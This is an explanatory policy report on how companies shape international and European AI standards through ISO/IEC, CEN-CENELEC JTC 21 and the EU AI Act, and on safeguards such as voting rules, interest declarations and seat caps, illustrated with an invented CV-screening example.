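# Limiting industry influence on international AI standards: what ISO, Codex Alimentarius and the tobacco treaty show

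## How standards are made and where industry can shape them

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets requirements, test methods or definitions for a product, system or process. Standards specify the thread on a bolt, the sulphur content of crushed rock and, increasingly, the checks a company runs on an artificial intelligence (AI) system before selling it. The best-known bodies that develop and publish standards are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which share a subcommittee for AI, SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, run a joint committee, JTC 21, which writes the standards that support the European Union's AI Act. Each country takes part through one national standards body, such as DIN in Germany, which sends experts to the committees and casts the country's vote.

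Standards are formally voluntary, but governments use them to fill in the details of laws, so a committee's text can determine whether a product can be sold. The companies subject to a standard usually help write it. They know the product best, but they also gain or lose money depending on the wording. The same problem now arises for AI safety standards, which cover testing for, managing or limiting serious harm from AI systems, including the most capable models.

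There are four main ways to limit industry influence on standards. ISO and IEC keep industry in the committee and balance it against other interests. The Codex Alimentarius, the food-standards programme of two United Nations agencies, lets governments decide while companies observe and comment. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which protects health policy from tobacco interests, shuts the industry out. The fourth way is for a public authority to draft the text, or at least approve it before it takes effect.

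### From proposal to publication

ISO told its members in May 2026 that ISO and IEC committees would work under a single rulebook from 5 October (ISO, 2026). That rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, sets out the steps for developing a standard (ISO/IEC, 2026).

An ISO or IEC standard starts with a proposal. It can come from a national standards body, a committee, its secretariat, ISO's or IEC's own management, or a not-for-profit membership organisation with the right liaison status. A company cannot file one in its own name. The proposer must make every effort to attach a first working draft, or at least an outline, and nominates the project leader who will manage the text. Committee members then vote on whether to accept the work, and a handful of them must promise to provide experts.

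Those experts form a working group and write the working draft. They act in a personal capacity, not as official representatives of whoever appointed them, although an employer may well be paying for their time. Once they agree, the draft goes to the full committee. National bodies have eight to sixteen weeks to comment, the committee must respond to every comment, and the draft can go through several rounds of this.

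The loop ends with consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides which interests count as "concerned" and whether opposition is sustained. Opponents have a right to be heard and to appeal, but they have no veto because consensus does not require unanimity.

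The next stage is the enquiry, a twelve-week period in which every national body can vote and comment on the draft. The public can see the draft at this stage. According to ISO's guide to voting, members show it to the widest possible range of people at home and base their vote on the replies. European drafts go through a similar enquiry. For example, DIN (2026) published the draft of EN 18286, a European standard on quality management for AI providers, on 20 February 2026 and took comments until 20 April. If an ISO or IEC draft needs technical changes after the enquiry, the revised text usually goes to a final six-week ballot. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Nobody may make technical changes after that, and the standard is then published.

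*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes some extra steps in the European route. The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts the work with a formal request. JTC 21 drafts the text and adds Annex Z, which matches the standard's requirements to specific provisions of the law. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the match before the national bodies hold their enquiry and final vote.

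### How a voluntary text gains legal force

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission requests to support an EU law and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, authorities presume that whoever follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. For AI, the Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) covers ten topics, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

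CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that the first standard supporting the AI Act, on quality management, had been published. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

A company may still prove compliance in another way, but it then has to defend its own method line by line, as Bisconti and Galisai point out. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, goes further in a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, saying that in practice the harmonised standard can be the only way to show compliance.

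In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard even though a private body had written it. The case began when a youth centre in Dublin cracked because the rock under its floors contained pyrite. Repairs cost €1.5 million, and the builder sued the supplier. Ireland's Supreme Court then asked whether EU judges had the power to interpret the European standard for aggregates. The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law", because its provisions determine whether a product is presumed to comply with EU law. It also stressed that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the drafting of such standards, and noted that, under the construction law in question, member states may not impose extra requirements on products that comply.

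If standards are part of the law, people should presumably be able to read them. Standards bodies normally sell their texts (DIN charged at least €149.80 for the draft of EN 18286). In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards. CEN-CENELEC reported the outcome in *ECJ* (2024) and reassured readers that copyright in the standards was "not in question".

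The Commission has been slower to accept what these rulings imply about its own role. It replied to Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that had complained about JTC 21, that it "is not responsible for the content" that the standards bodies produce. The European Ombudsman found this hard to reconcile with the case law. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed on 27 November. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge (2026) treat the tension as a real dilemma for the EU, which has strong incentives to delegate detailed AI rules to private bodies but also strong political reasons to keep control of them.

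Trade law also gives governments a reason to adopt international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, member states must use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim. A regulation that follows them is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A government that wants a stricter rule may have to justify it to its trading partners. An ISO or IEC standard can therefore become part of the law in countries whose experts never attended the meetings where it was written.

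### Six stages at which a company can shape a standard

In an invented example, a committee is writing a standard for measuring the error rate of AI tools that screen job applications. One developer, Firm A, sells a tool that wrongly sorts 2 per cent of neatly typed CVs and 9 per cent of scanned ones. Buyers and regulators worry about error rates above 5 per cent.

Firm A can influence a standard most easily through the choice of topic. It proposes, through its national standards body, a standard that covers how to report an error rate but not how high a rate is tolerable. Widening the scope later takes a two-thirds majority, and the firm's nominee may already be running the project. The firm's motives are hard to judge because there is also a respectable argument for leaving out error thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai hold that a general AI standard cannot set thresholds that make sense in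 every sector.

Firms can also shape a standard by supplying evidence and test methods. Suppose Firm A offers the committee a free test set in which 90 per cent of the CVs are typed and 10 per cent scanned. Its tool scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.7 per cent, whereas on an even mix it would score 5.5 per cent. Firm A can get the lower figure without falsifying anything. There is a lot of room for this in AI because evaluation practice is immature and, as Bisconti and Galisai note, small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance. The European Commission has asked for standards under which providers select and declare their own accuracy metrics, so it matters a good deal how far a standard limits their choice.

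Changing one word during drafting can turn a requirement ("shall") into a recommendation ("should"). Under a draft clause, providers *shall* report errors on scanned documents separately. Firm A's engineer suggests *should* instead, citing the cost to small companies, and the group agrees. The firm can now leave its 9 per cent error rate on scanned documents out of its report and still comply.

Only national bodies, not firms, vote on ISO/IEC drafts. Each body decides its position domestically, so a firm with offices in six countries can try to get the same comments into six national positions. The counting rules also favour those who can write technical comments, because ISO/IEC disregard a negative vote submitted without them. A consumer group that persuades its national body to vote against a draft must still help it write technical comments to justify the vote.

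A firm can use deadlines to block a standard or to get its own proposal adopted. Under the 2026 rules, a project lapses automatically if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, unless it gets the one extension allowed, of up to twelve months. If Firm A wants no standard, it can keep raising objections until the project lapses. If it wants its own test set adopted, an approaching deadline helps because nobody has time to build another. Slow progress alone is poor evidence of obstruction, though. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays to their AI work in September 2024, and the European Commission set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, citing the subject's technical complexity and novelty.

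In the last stage, the standard is taken up into law. Firm A lobbies the Commission to cite the finished standard, or presses CEN and CENELEC to adopt an ISO version of it. Before citing a standard, the Commission must check that it satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission has also told CEN and CENELEC not to build on ISO or IEC standards unless these are compatible with the AI Act. Where suitable standards are missing, it can adopt a text of its own, called a common specification. If the Commission does cite Firm A's standard, the test that produced 2.7 per cent gains legal weight. If the Court's reasoning about gravel also applies to AI, national governments could not insist on the harder test.

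### Interest, conflict of interest, influence and capture

An *interest* is different from a *conflict of interest*, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Firm A has an interest because it does better under one wording than under another. Its rivals, its customers and the people whose CVs the tool rejects have interests too. A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private stake could bias a judgement made for the public. Firm A's engineer has one when, as project leader, she picks the test set. The term describes her position and does not imply wrongdoing, since she may choose honestly.

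*Influence* means that the result differs from what the committee would have written without Firm A. It can improve the standard, as when the firm's engineer shows that a tenth of the labels in the test set are wrong and the committee corrects them, which benefits everyone. *Capture* is more serious. It means that a standards body regularly serves the industry at the public's expense across many decisions, so one softened verb is not enough to establish it.

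### Four levels of evidence

Critics often see evidence that committee members have interests at stake and conclude that industry has captured the committee. Sorting the evidence into four levels makes this leap easier to spot.

1. **Who took part.** Developers employ 15 of the 20 experts in the error-rate group.
2. **Whether procedure changed.** The committee adopts a rule that no firm may both supply the test set and lead the project, and applies it.
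3. **Whether the text changed.** The published standard prescribes an even mix of typed and scanned CVs where the earlier draft had nine to one, and the record links the change to the new rule.
4. **Whether outcomes in the world changed.** Screening tools go on to reject fewer applicants by mistake.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A committee can follow a new rule fully and publish the same text it would have published without it. A stricter text may change nothing if no one uses it in purchasing or enforcement.

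Level 1 evidence is the easiest to collect, and both sides in the argument over JTC 21 have relied on it. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that big technology companies dominate the committee. The Commission replied that the number of civil-society experts was exceptionally high. Both claims could be true, but neither is enough to establish what went into the drafts.

Counting the industry experts on a committee can overstate or understate industry's influence. If about half of the 15 developers' experts work for firms whose tools do best on scanned CVs, they will disagree with the other half over the test set, and industry's majority won't help predict which side wins. On another committee, the only expert from a developer could have a lot of influence because she leads the project and brought the only test set available. Even when firms hold most of the seats and like the final text,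 the technical evidence may have favoured that text anyway. Showing influence requires a comparison, such as between the drafts before and after a firm's comments, or between two similar committees that worked under different rules.

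## Who writes AI standards now

No public list shows who writes Europe's AI standards and who pays them. There are two very different descriptions of JTC 21, the committee that drafts the standards, and both may be accurate. According to one, companies and consultancies supply most of the experts. According to the other, most experts come from civil society, public authorities and universities, or work independently.

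### Two counts of the same committee

For its January 2025 report *Bias baked in*, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21. It added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, and a few from conference biographies and similar pages, for a total of 143 names.

| Group | Experts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
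| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else (by subtraction) | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together account for 78 people, or 55 per cent of the list. More than half of the 54 company experts worked for European firms, in fields from telecoms to medical devices, and most of those firms had only one expert. American firms supplied just under a quarter of the 54, including four people each from Microsoft and IBM, and Huawei supplied another four. Together, American companies and Huawei made up about 12 per cent of the whole list. Corporate Europe Observatory bases its argument that Big Tech dominates JTC 21 more on its interviews than on this count.

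The other description comes from the committee, JTC 21. Its task group on inclusiveness, chaired by a representative of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), launched a questionnaire on 14 March 2025 about experts' nationality, gender and the interests they represent. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not give the number of replies, a breakdown by group or a definition of "independents". The results are on an internal platform.

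A year earlier, however, the European Commission acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants" in the committee, although the Commission had no official figures at the time.

How consultants classify themselves could account for the whole difference. If the 29 people in the last row of the table are all officials, academics, campaigners or independents, 65 of the 143, or 45 per cent, are outside industry. If just seven of the 24 consultants call themselves independent, that number rises to 72 and industry loses its majority. If all 24 do, the share outside industry rises to 62 per cent. A self-employed consultant may sincerely tick "independent" even if an AI developer is her main client.

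The result also depends on who answered the questionnaire, and people who care about inclusiveness are presumably more likely to answer one about it. The Commission has put the number of registered experts at more than 200. Suppose, hypothetically, that 120 of 200 experts work for industry, and that 48 of them reply, along with 56 of the other 80. Industry would then make up 60 per cent of the committee but only 46 per cent of the replies.

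The LinkedIn list could instead overstate industry's share, because consultants and company staff have commercial reasons to advertise their committee work. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to assume such a bias, and several of its sources thought the list looked right. But the group could not confirm every name, and it missed members who don't mention their role online.

### Why outsiders cannot check affiliations

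A register of the experts' employers would largely show who writes the standards. JTC 21's platform lists the experts, but the only affiliation it gives is the national standards body that appointed each one. An academic from Dublin and a software company's engineer would have the same affiliation listed if the Irish body had appointed both. Commission officials who can log in see no more detail. Corporate Europe Observatory also asked the committee's secretariat for a list of participants and got no reply.

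Under CEN and CENELEC's internal regulations, working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in their work. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) therefore tells readers that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body for details.

The second rule is in the code of conduct, which the chair presents at the start of each meeting. When participants use information that they received in the committee and that is not in the official minutes, they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of other participants without prior consent. Corporate Europe Observatory omits these conditions when it quotes the code as committing participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The rule does not stop an expert from naming her own employer. Some participants take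 the rules to be much broader. One, from a non-profit organisation, told Corporate Europe Observatory that they could not even discuss who was on the committee.

The Commission has defended the secrecy on grounds of data protection, copyright and the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Data protection is a fair reason for withholding names, but CEN and CENELEC could publish the questionnaire's results and response rate without identifying anyone.

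JTC 21 is fairly open for a standards committee. In autumn 2024 its then chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, published a dashboard of its projects, a step he called highly unusual for such a committee. A public website and the ETUC newsletter, which has about 500 subscribers, also cover its work. Anyone who wants more information can apply to join through a national body, but the non-profit expert said that just getting access to documents took nine months.

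### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory first made a request under EU access-to-documents law, asking the Commission in May 2025 for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one JTC 21 working group. The Commission answered in August that it held no such documents.

The group had already complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to declare their interests and clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. Its model was the Commission's own expert groups, which already have rules on membership and conflicts of interest.

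The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. She put 13 questions to the Commission, including how many JTC 21 members represented industry, consultancies, public authorities, civil society and academia. She also asked to inspect a list of members' names and affiliations.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that it had no official statistics, and pointed to the questionnaire. It argued that the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on public access covers only standards already cited in the Official Journal, because drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no legal effect. It also objected that the expert-group rules would exclude AI developers.

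In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, wrote that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work and supports inclusion. But she pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

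Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to the official summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews their standards meaningfully before approving them and is working to involve more civil society groups. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested how. Her office announced the outcome two days later under a headline about the request for transparency, not the finding in the Commission's favour.

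Anjinho could clear the Commission without deciding whether JTC 21 is balanced, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her remit. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, which regards the standards bodies' rules of procedure as their own internal matter. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reported in October that the Commission had proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the current one. The European Parliament and national governments could use it to go further and impose transparency duties on CEN and CENELEC directly.

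### Who does the drafting

Far fewer people write standards than appear on membership lists. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standardisation. One of them, an officer on a national AI committee, estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

Large companies have an advantage in getting among those five. Drafting often begins with an open call for contributions, according to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant. A company that already has an internal policy on, say, testing for bias can submit it, and the group then works from that text. The closer the final standard is to the policy, the less the company has to change. Small charities rarely have anything comparable to submit.

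Multinationals can also join the national standards body of every country where they have a branch. An anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until others learned that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen experts from different countries who worked for the same company defend each other's comments. These accounts are better evidence of coordination than any headcount, but they do not show how often it happens or whether it changed a draft.

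More is known about who sits on the national committees, where countries decide how to vote. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) puts the share of experts representing corporate interests at 56 per cent in France, 50 per cent in the United Kingdom and 58 per cent in the Netherlands. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led the German, British and Irish delegations to JTC 21, and Microsoft's Dublin office hosted a plenary meeting in February 2024. A delegation leader has to present the national committee's agreed position even if her employer dislikes it, but she has some discretion over how she presents it. One expert remarked that a delegate can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object.

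The Commission saw nothing wrong with the Dublin meeting. It replied that the national body hosting a plenary chooses the venue, and that a university hosted the next one, in Bath. That is a reasonable explanation for this venue, and where a meeting is held is in any case weak evidence of influence over a standard's text.

Other interests also hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small and medium-sized firms, runs the JTC 21 working group on standards for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, has experts in every working group. Civil-society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the drafts. But small firms are part of industry too, and may share large developers' dislike of expensive requirements. ETUC and ANEC have no vote, and money also constrains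 them. The Commission gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, of which AI is only one part. ANEC gets €1.37 million.

The interviews in *Bias baked in* are limited because no company's expert gives the other side of these stories. The interviewees it quotes by name are the committee's chair and vice-chair and representatives of trade unions, consumers and a civil-liberties group.

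### SC 42 and the international drafts

JTC 21 based some of its standards on existing texts. Its dashboard showed that more than a third of the standards under development were highly similar to ISO/IEC standards. The dashboard listed an editor for seven of those ISO/IEC standards, and six of the seven editors represented companies.

Even less is known about who takes part in SC 42. In January 2025 its chair was an executive of Huawei's research arm, and the leaders of its working groups included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia and a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. People who had worked in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that JTC 21 was more diverse, and that nearly everyone at the international level came from Big Tech. The most recent participation figures the group could find for ISO were from a 2004 study, in which industry and consultants made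 up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3 per cent. That study was done long before SC 42 existed, so it is weak evidence of who takes part in it. The consumer, trade union, environmental and small-business organisations that have a right to take part in European standardisation have no automatic right to do so at ISO and IEC.

An expert who sat on both committees described one result of this. Under ISO/IEC's definition of risk, a company could weigh the danger to people's rights against its own opportunities and profit. The expert said nobody in SC 42 challenged this until JTC 21 had to apply the concept to a law on safety and fundamental rights. If that is right, nobody needed to lobby for the definition at the European stage, because it came with the international texts.

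ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI, better shows how much an editor can achieve. A Microsoft employee edited it in SC 42 and then the related project in JTC 21. The same expert described a big push from the United States and Big Tech to make ISO/IEC 42001 the quality-management standard for the AI Act. The push failed, and JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line, following it where possible and departing from it elsewhere. The Commission also judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable because it deals with risks to an organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights.

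One company's employee was the editor at both levels, but the international standard still did not pass unchanged into European law. Much of its wording may have survived. Only a comparison of the successive drafts could show how much, and they are confidential.

### Late standards and the AI Act's postponed duties

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and companies were supposed to have harmonised standards well before then. In April 2025, CEN-CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that work on the standards would continue into 2026 to ensure that they reflected the state of the art and had consensus support. The first standard to gain legal force, on quality management, did so on 14 October 2026, ten weeks after the original start date.

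In November 2025 the Commission had already proposed postponing the duties until standards and other support were ready. They would start no later than 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the EU's deregulation drive was delaying the Act. Industry complained that the drive was too slow, while digital-rights groups complained that it went too far.

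Late standards gave the European Commission a practical argument for postponement, since without a delay companies would have had to work out for themselves how to comply. The amendments it introduced were also part of a wider programme to make the EU more competitive and reduce regulatory burdens.

Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that companies slowed the AI Act standards down on purpose because Big Tech would rather do the work at ISO and IEC. The group found that the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. But the quality management standard was the first to be finished, so this dispute does not explain why the others took even longer.

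There are more ordinary explanations for the delay. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act had its final wording, and harmonised standards had never before had to deal explicitly with fundamental rights. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together. Such problems take time to fix even if everyone is acting in good faith.

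Companies' incentives also changed. While the 2026 date held, late standards hurt any firm that wanted a safe way to comply. Once the Commission proposed to link the start of the duties to the standards, a firm that disliked the duties could gain from every extra month. But much of the delay, and the interviewees' suspicions, came before that proposal. Proving that a company delayed the standards on purpose would take more specific evidence, such as a record of it repeatedly reopening points that the group had settled. The minutes might contain such a record, but they are not public.

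### Who writes the rules for the most capable models

JTC 21 is writing standards for high-risk systems under the AI Act. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the Act relies first on a code of practice. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting, and the Commission received 430 submissions. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. In January 2025, before the code was finished, Corporate Europe Observatory predicted that the developers would do most of the work.

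In the United States, the central public body is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit organisation, casts the country's vote at ISO, but NIST can write its own guidance. For its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing AI risks, NIST held workshops and published drafts for comment. Companies and anyone else could argue for changes, but NIST alone decided on the final text. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute. The center has tested advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers, so it depends on those companies for access.

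Developers can also work outside standards bodies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable models, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes reports on topics such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. Such a group is useful because its members have seen problems in unreleased models that outsiders have not. But it admits only companies that build frontier models, and unlike ISO standards, its reports do not have to go through a public enquiry or a vote by national bodies.

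California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, gives this kind of document some legal relevance. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. Developers must follow their own frameworks, but they do not have to adopt any particular standard and gain no presumption of conformity if they do. The law lists industry consensus alongside national and international standards without specifying who must take part for a consensus to count, so a practice that a few developers agreed among themselves could plausibly qualify.

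## The case for keeping industry in the committee

Supporters of the ISO and IEC model want companies in the committee because companies know how the product works, would be the ones applying the standard, and can ignore a standard they had no part in writing. These supporters accept that company experts have interests of their own, and rely on voting rules and the other committee members to keep those interests in check.

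### What a committee would lose without companies

In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission argued that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise". The CV-screening example shows why this is plausible, and how keeping a company out can leave it with an easier standard. Firm A's engineer may know, from a year of customer complaints, that most errors on scanned CVs come from two-column layouts. A committee of academics and campaigners could write a test for scanned CVs that includes no two-column layouts. Firm A would pass easily, and the applicants would be no better off.

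Companies also have to apply the standards the committee writes. The Commission pointed out that private firms are the main users of harmonised standards, which give them legal certainty, and concluded that it is reasonable for them to take an active part. An engineer who will have to run a test can warn the committee that it takes three weeks per software update, or that two laboratories get different results from it. The second warning could keep the standard from failing the Commission's review, because the checklist for AI standards includes reproducible tests.

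Keeping industry in the committee may also help a standard gain acceptance. ISO/IEC treat consensus as necessary for standards to be "accepted and widely used". Since ISO standards are voluntary, a committee that left out the large AI developers might publish a strict text that none of them adopts. They could follow a document of their own instead, and they already have a place to write one in the Frontier Model Forum.

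This argument gets weaker as a standard gains legal weight. A company that sells recruitment software in the EU has good reason to follow a cited harmonised standard whether or not its staff helped write it. Companies can more credibly threaten to ignore voluntary international standards, which include most of what SC 42 produces.

Rivalry between companies also gives the committee model some protection. A cloud provider, a bank and a maker of hospital software don't want the same standard, and each has a reason to expose a test that favours one of the others. But rivalry won't help when a requirement costs all of them money.

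Hennessy and Mügge find that the EU has a range of robust tactics for interfering in technical standard-setting, but that using them might damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation as a whole. For example, experts might stop volunteering for committees whose work officials keep overriding. This risk is a reason for governments to be restrained.

### Would conflict-of-interest rules empty the room?

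Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to work under rules like those for the expert groups that advise the European Commission on policy and legislation. The Commission called those rules unsuitable. They require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest and to report any that arises later. People who work for AI providers could not sign such a declaration, so they would have to leave, "depriving the standardisation process of much needed technical industry expertise".

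That is a good argument against copying the expert-group rules in full, but it is weak against most of what the campaigners asked for. They mainly wanted the committee to publish experts' affiliations and consultants to name their clients, and engineers can disclose their employers without losing their seats. The Commission replied to the request to publish affiliations only by saying that someone would have to assess the impact on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

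The expert-group rules are also less strict than the reply suggests. The Commission's 2016 decision on these groups requires a declaration of interests from people appointed in a personal capacity, who are supposed to act independently. Companies and trade associations can join the same groups openly, as organisations. The Commission can therefore hear from industry without treating its representatives as neutral, and a standards committee could do the same.

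### The safeguards at ISO and IEC

A company can't get more votes at ISO or IEC by sending more people. In joint ISO/IEC committees and their subcommittees, such as SC 42, each country gets one vote no matter how many AI experts it has, and a country with separate ISO and IEC members may send only one delegation.

Objectors can block a draft more easily than the two-thirds approval requirement suggests, because a draft also fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Suppose that 30 participating members vote, 22 in favour and 8 against. The 73 per cent in favour meets the two-thirds requirement, but the draft fails because 27 per cent of all votes are against it. However, national bodies that never joined the committee may also vote on enquiry and final drafts. If ten of them vote in favour, the objections fall to 20 per cent and the draft passes. Supporters of a draft can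 therefore get it approved with votes from countries that took no part in the work.

The committee's leaders judge whether there is consensus, so their loyalties matter. A chair has no vote, cannot also be a national delegate to the committee, and can serve for nine years at most. Convenors, who run the working groups, serve terms of up to three years, with no limit on the number of terms. Chairs, convenors, project leaders and editors must all act "in a purely international capacity" and give up any national position. An engineer from a Californian AI company who becomes a project leader must therefore stop arguing for the American position, but the duty as worded doesn't cover her employer's position.

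ISO has since gone further with its committee leaders. Under *TMB Communiqué No. 83* (June 2026), an update from the board that oversees ISO's technical work, chairs, committee managers and convenors must put neutrality and the international interest first.

Groups without a national seat can take part through liaison status. The ISO/IEC Directives reserve it for non-profit or intergovernmental organisations, and two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve each application. Liaison organisations with full committee access can propose standards, appoint experts and supply project leaders, but they cannot vote. The committee must treat their comments the same way as a country's. Consumer federations and trade unions can qualify, but so can manufacturers' associations and industrial consortia. A large company may therefore be heard through both its national body and its trade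 association.

ISO's *Stakeholder engagement guidance* (2026) asks national bodies to place every expert in one of eight categories: industry, commerce and finance; government; consumers; labour; academic and research bodies; independent testing and certification bodies; non-governmental organisations; and standards bodies (for staff who act as neutral facilitators). Consultants hired by industry count as industry. This sensible rule would remove much of the doubt about who is "independent" in JTC 21, provided that consultants are honest about their clients.

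ISO recommends, but does not require, that national bodies then look for and correct gaps and overrepresentation, and that working groups review their own balance at least once a year. It sets no maximum share for any category.

Under the same guidance, a national body should consider becoming an observer if only one or very few organisations in its country care about a subject and it has tried and failed to interest others. This would make it harder for a single company to speak for a country. But observers can still vote on enquiry and final drafts, so the company's view could still influence the country's vote.

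### What participants must declare

ISO adopted a single policy on conflicts of interest in 2025. In June 2026, it told technical committees to apply the policy by inviting participants to declare their interests at the start of every meeting. It also told them that working-group experts naturally have interests to protect, and that representing those interests in a spirit of consensus-building "is not in itself a conflict of interest". Experts don't have to make a separate declaration if their only interest is the one everybody already knows about.

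Firm A's engineer can therefore attend every meeting without declaring anything, as long as the group knows where she works. A consultant with an undisclosed client should declare that client. If the guidance works as intended, it will mainly expose hidden clients, which is worth doing. It won't address the engineer's choice of a test set that favors her employer's product, although that is a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense.

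ISO also describes the expert's role somewhat inconsistently. Under the Directives, an expert appointed by a country acts in a personal capacity, but in the June guidance the same expert is a stakeholder representative. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they call for different safeguards. An independent adviser should have no stake in the outcome, while a representative should have a known stake and face people with opposing ones.

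Participants must also follow the codes of conduct of ISO and IEC. ISO's *Guidance and process for addressing misconduct and breaches* (2020) applied its code to national bodies, experts, committee leaders and ISO's staff, and covered conduct in meetings, during breaks, at social events and between meetings.

The ISO/IEC rules on committees, working groups and ballots lack some obvious protections. They don't limit how many experts one company may have in a group. A committee may cap the number of experts per country, but a company with staff in six countries could still have experts appointed from all six. The rules also don't require experts to recuse themselves from decisions that affect their employers, and they don't provide for a public register of interests. The June guidance covers declarations inside the meeting, but not recusal or a public register.

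### Limits on each group's share of the seats

The United States has a stricter rule for its domestic standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write American National Standards and sets the procedures they must follow. Under its criteria, no interest category should make up more than one-third of the body that approves a safety standard, or a majority of the body that approves any other standard. The usual categories are producers, users and general interest.

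This would greatly change the makeup of the hypothetical error-rate committee, where developers employ 15 of the 20 experts. To keep all 15, the committee would need 30 other members instead of 5. If it could not find anyone else, it would have to cut the number of developer-employed experts to 2.

The rule has two weaknesses. It applies to the people who approve a standard, so a small drafting group can still consist mostly of producers. "Users" are also often companies. The users of a CV-screening tool, for example, are employers, who may dislike an expensive test as much as the developer does. In a body of 21, seven developers and seven employers would satisfy the one-third criterion and hold two-thirds of the votes, while rejected applicants would have to be represented within the general-interest group.

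ANSI's criterion directly constrains participation, since a standards developer that ignores it risks losing its accreditation. Researchers could use the criterion's two thresholds to test whether it also changes the text of standards. They could compare safety committees with similar committees that only have to keep any single interest from holding a majority, and see whether producers' amendments fail more often in the safety committees.

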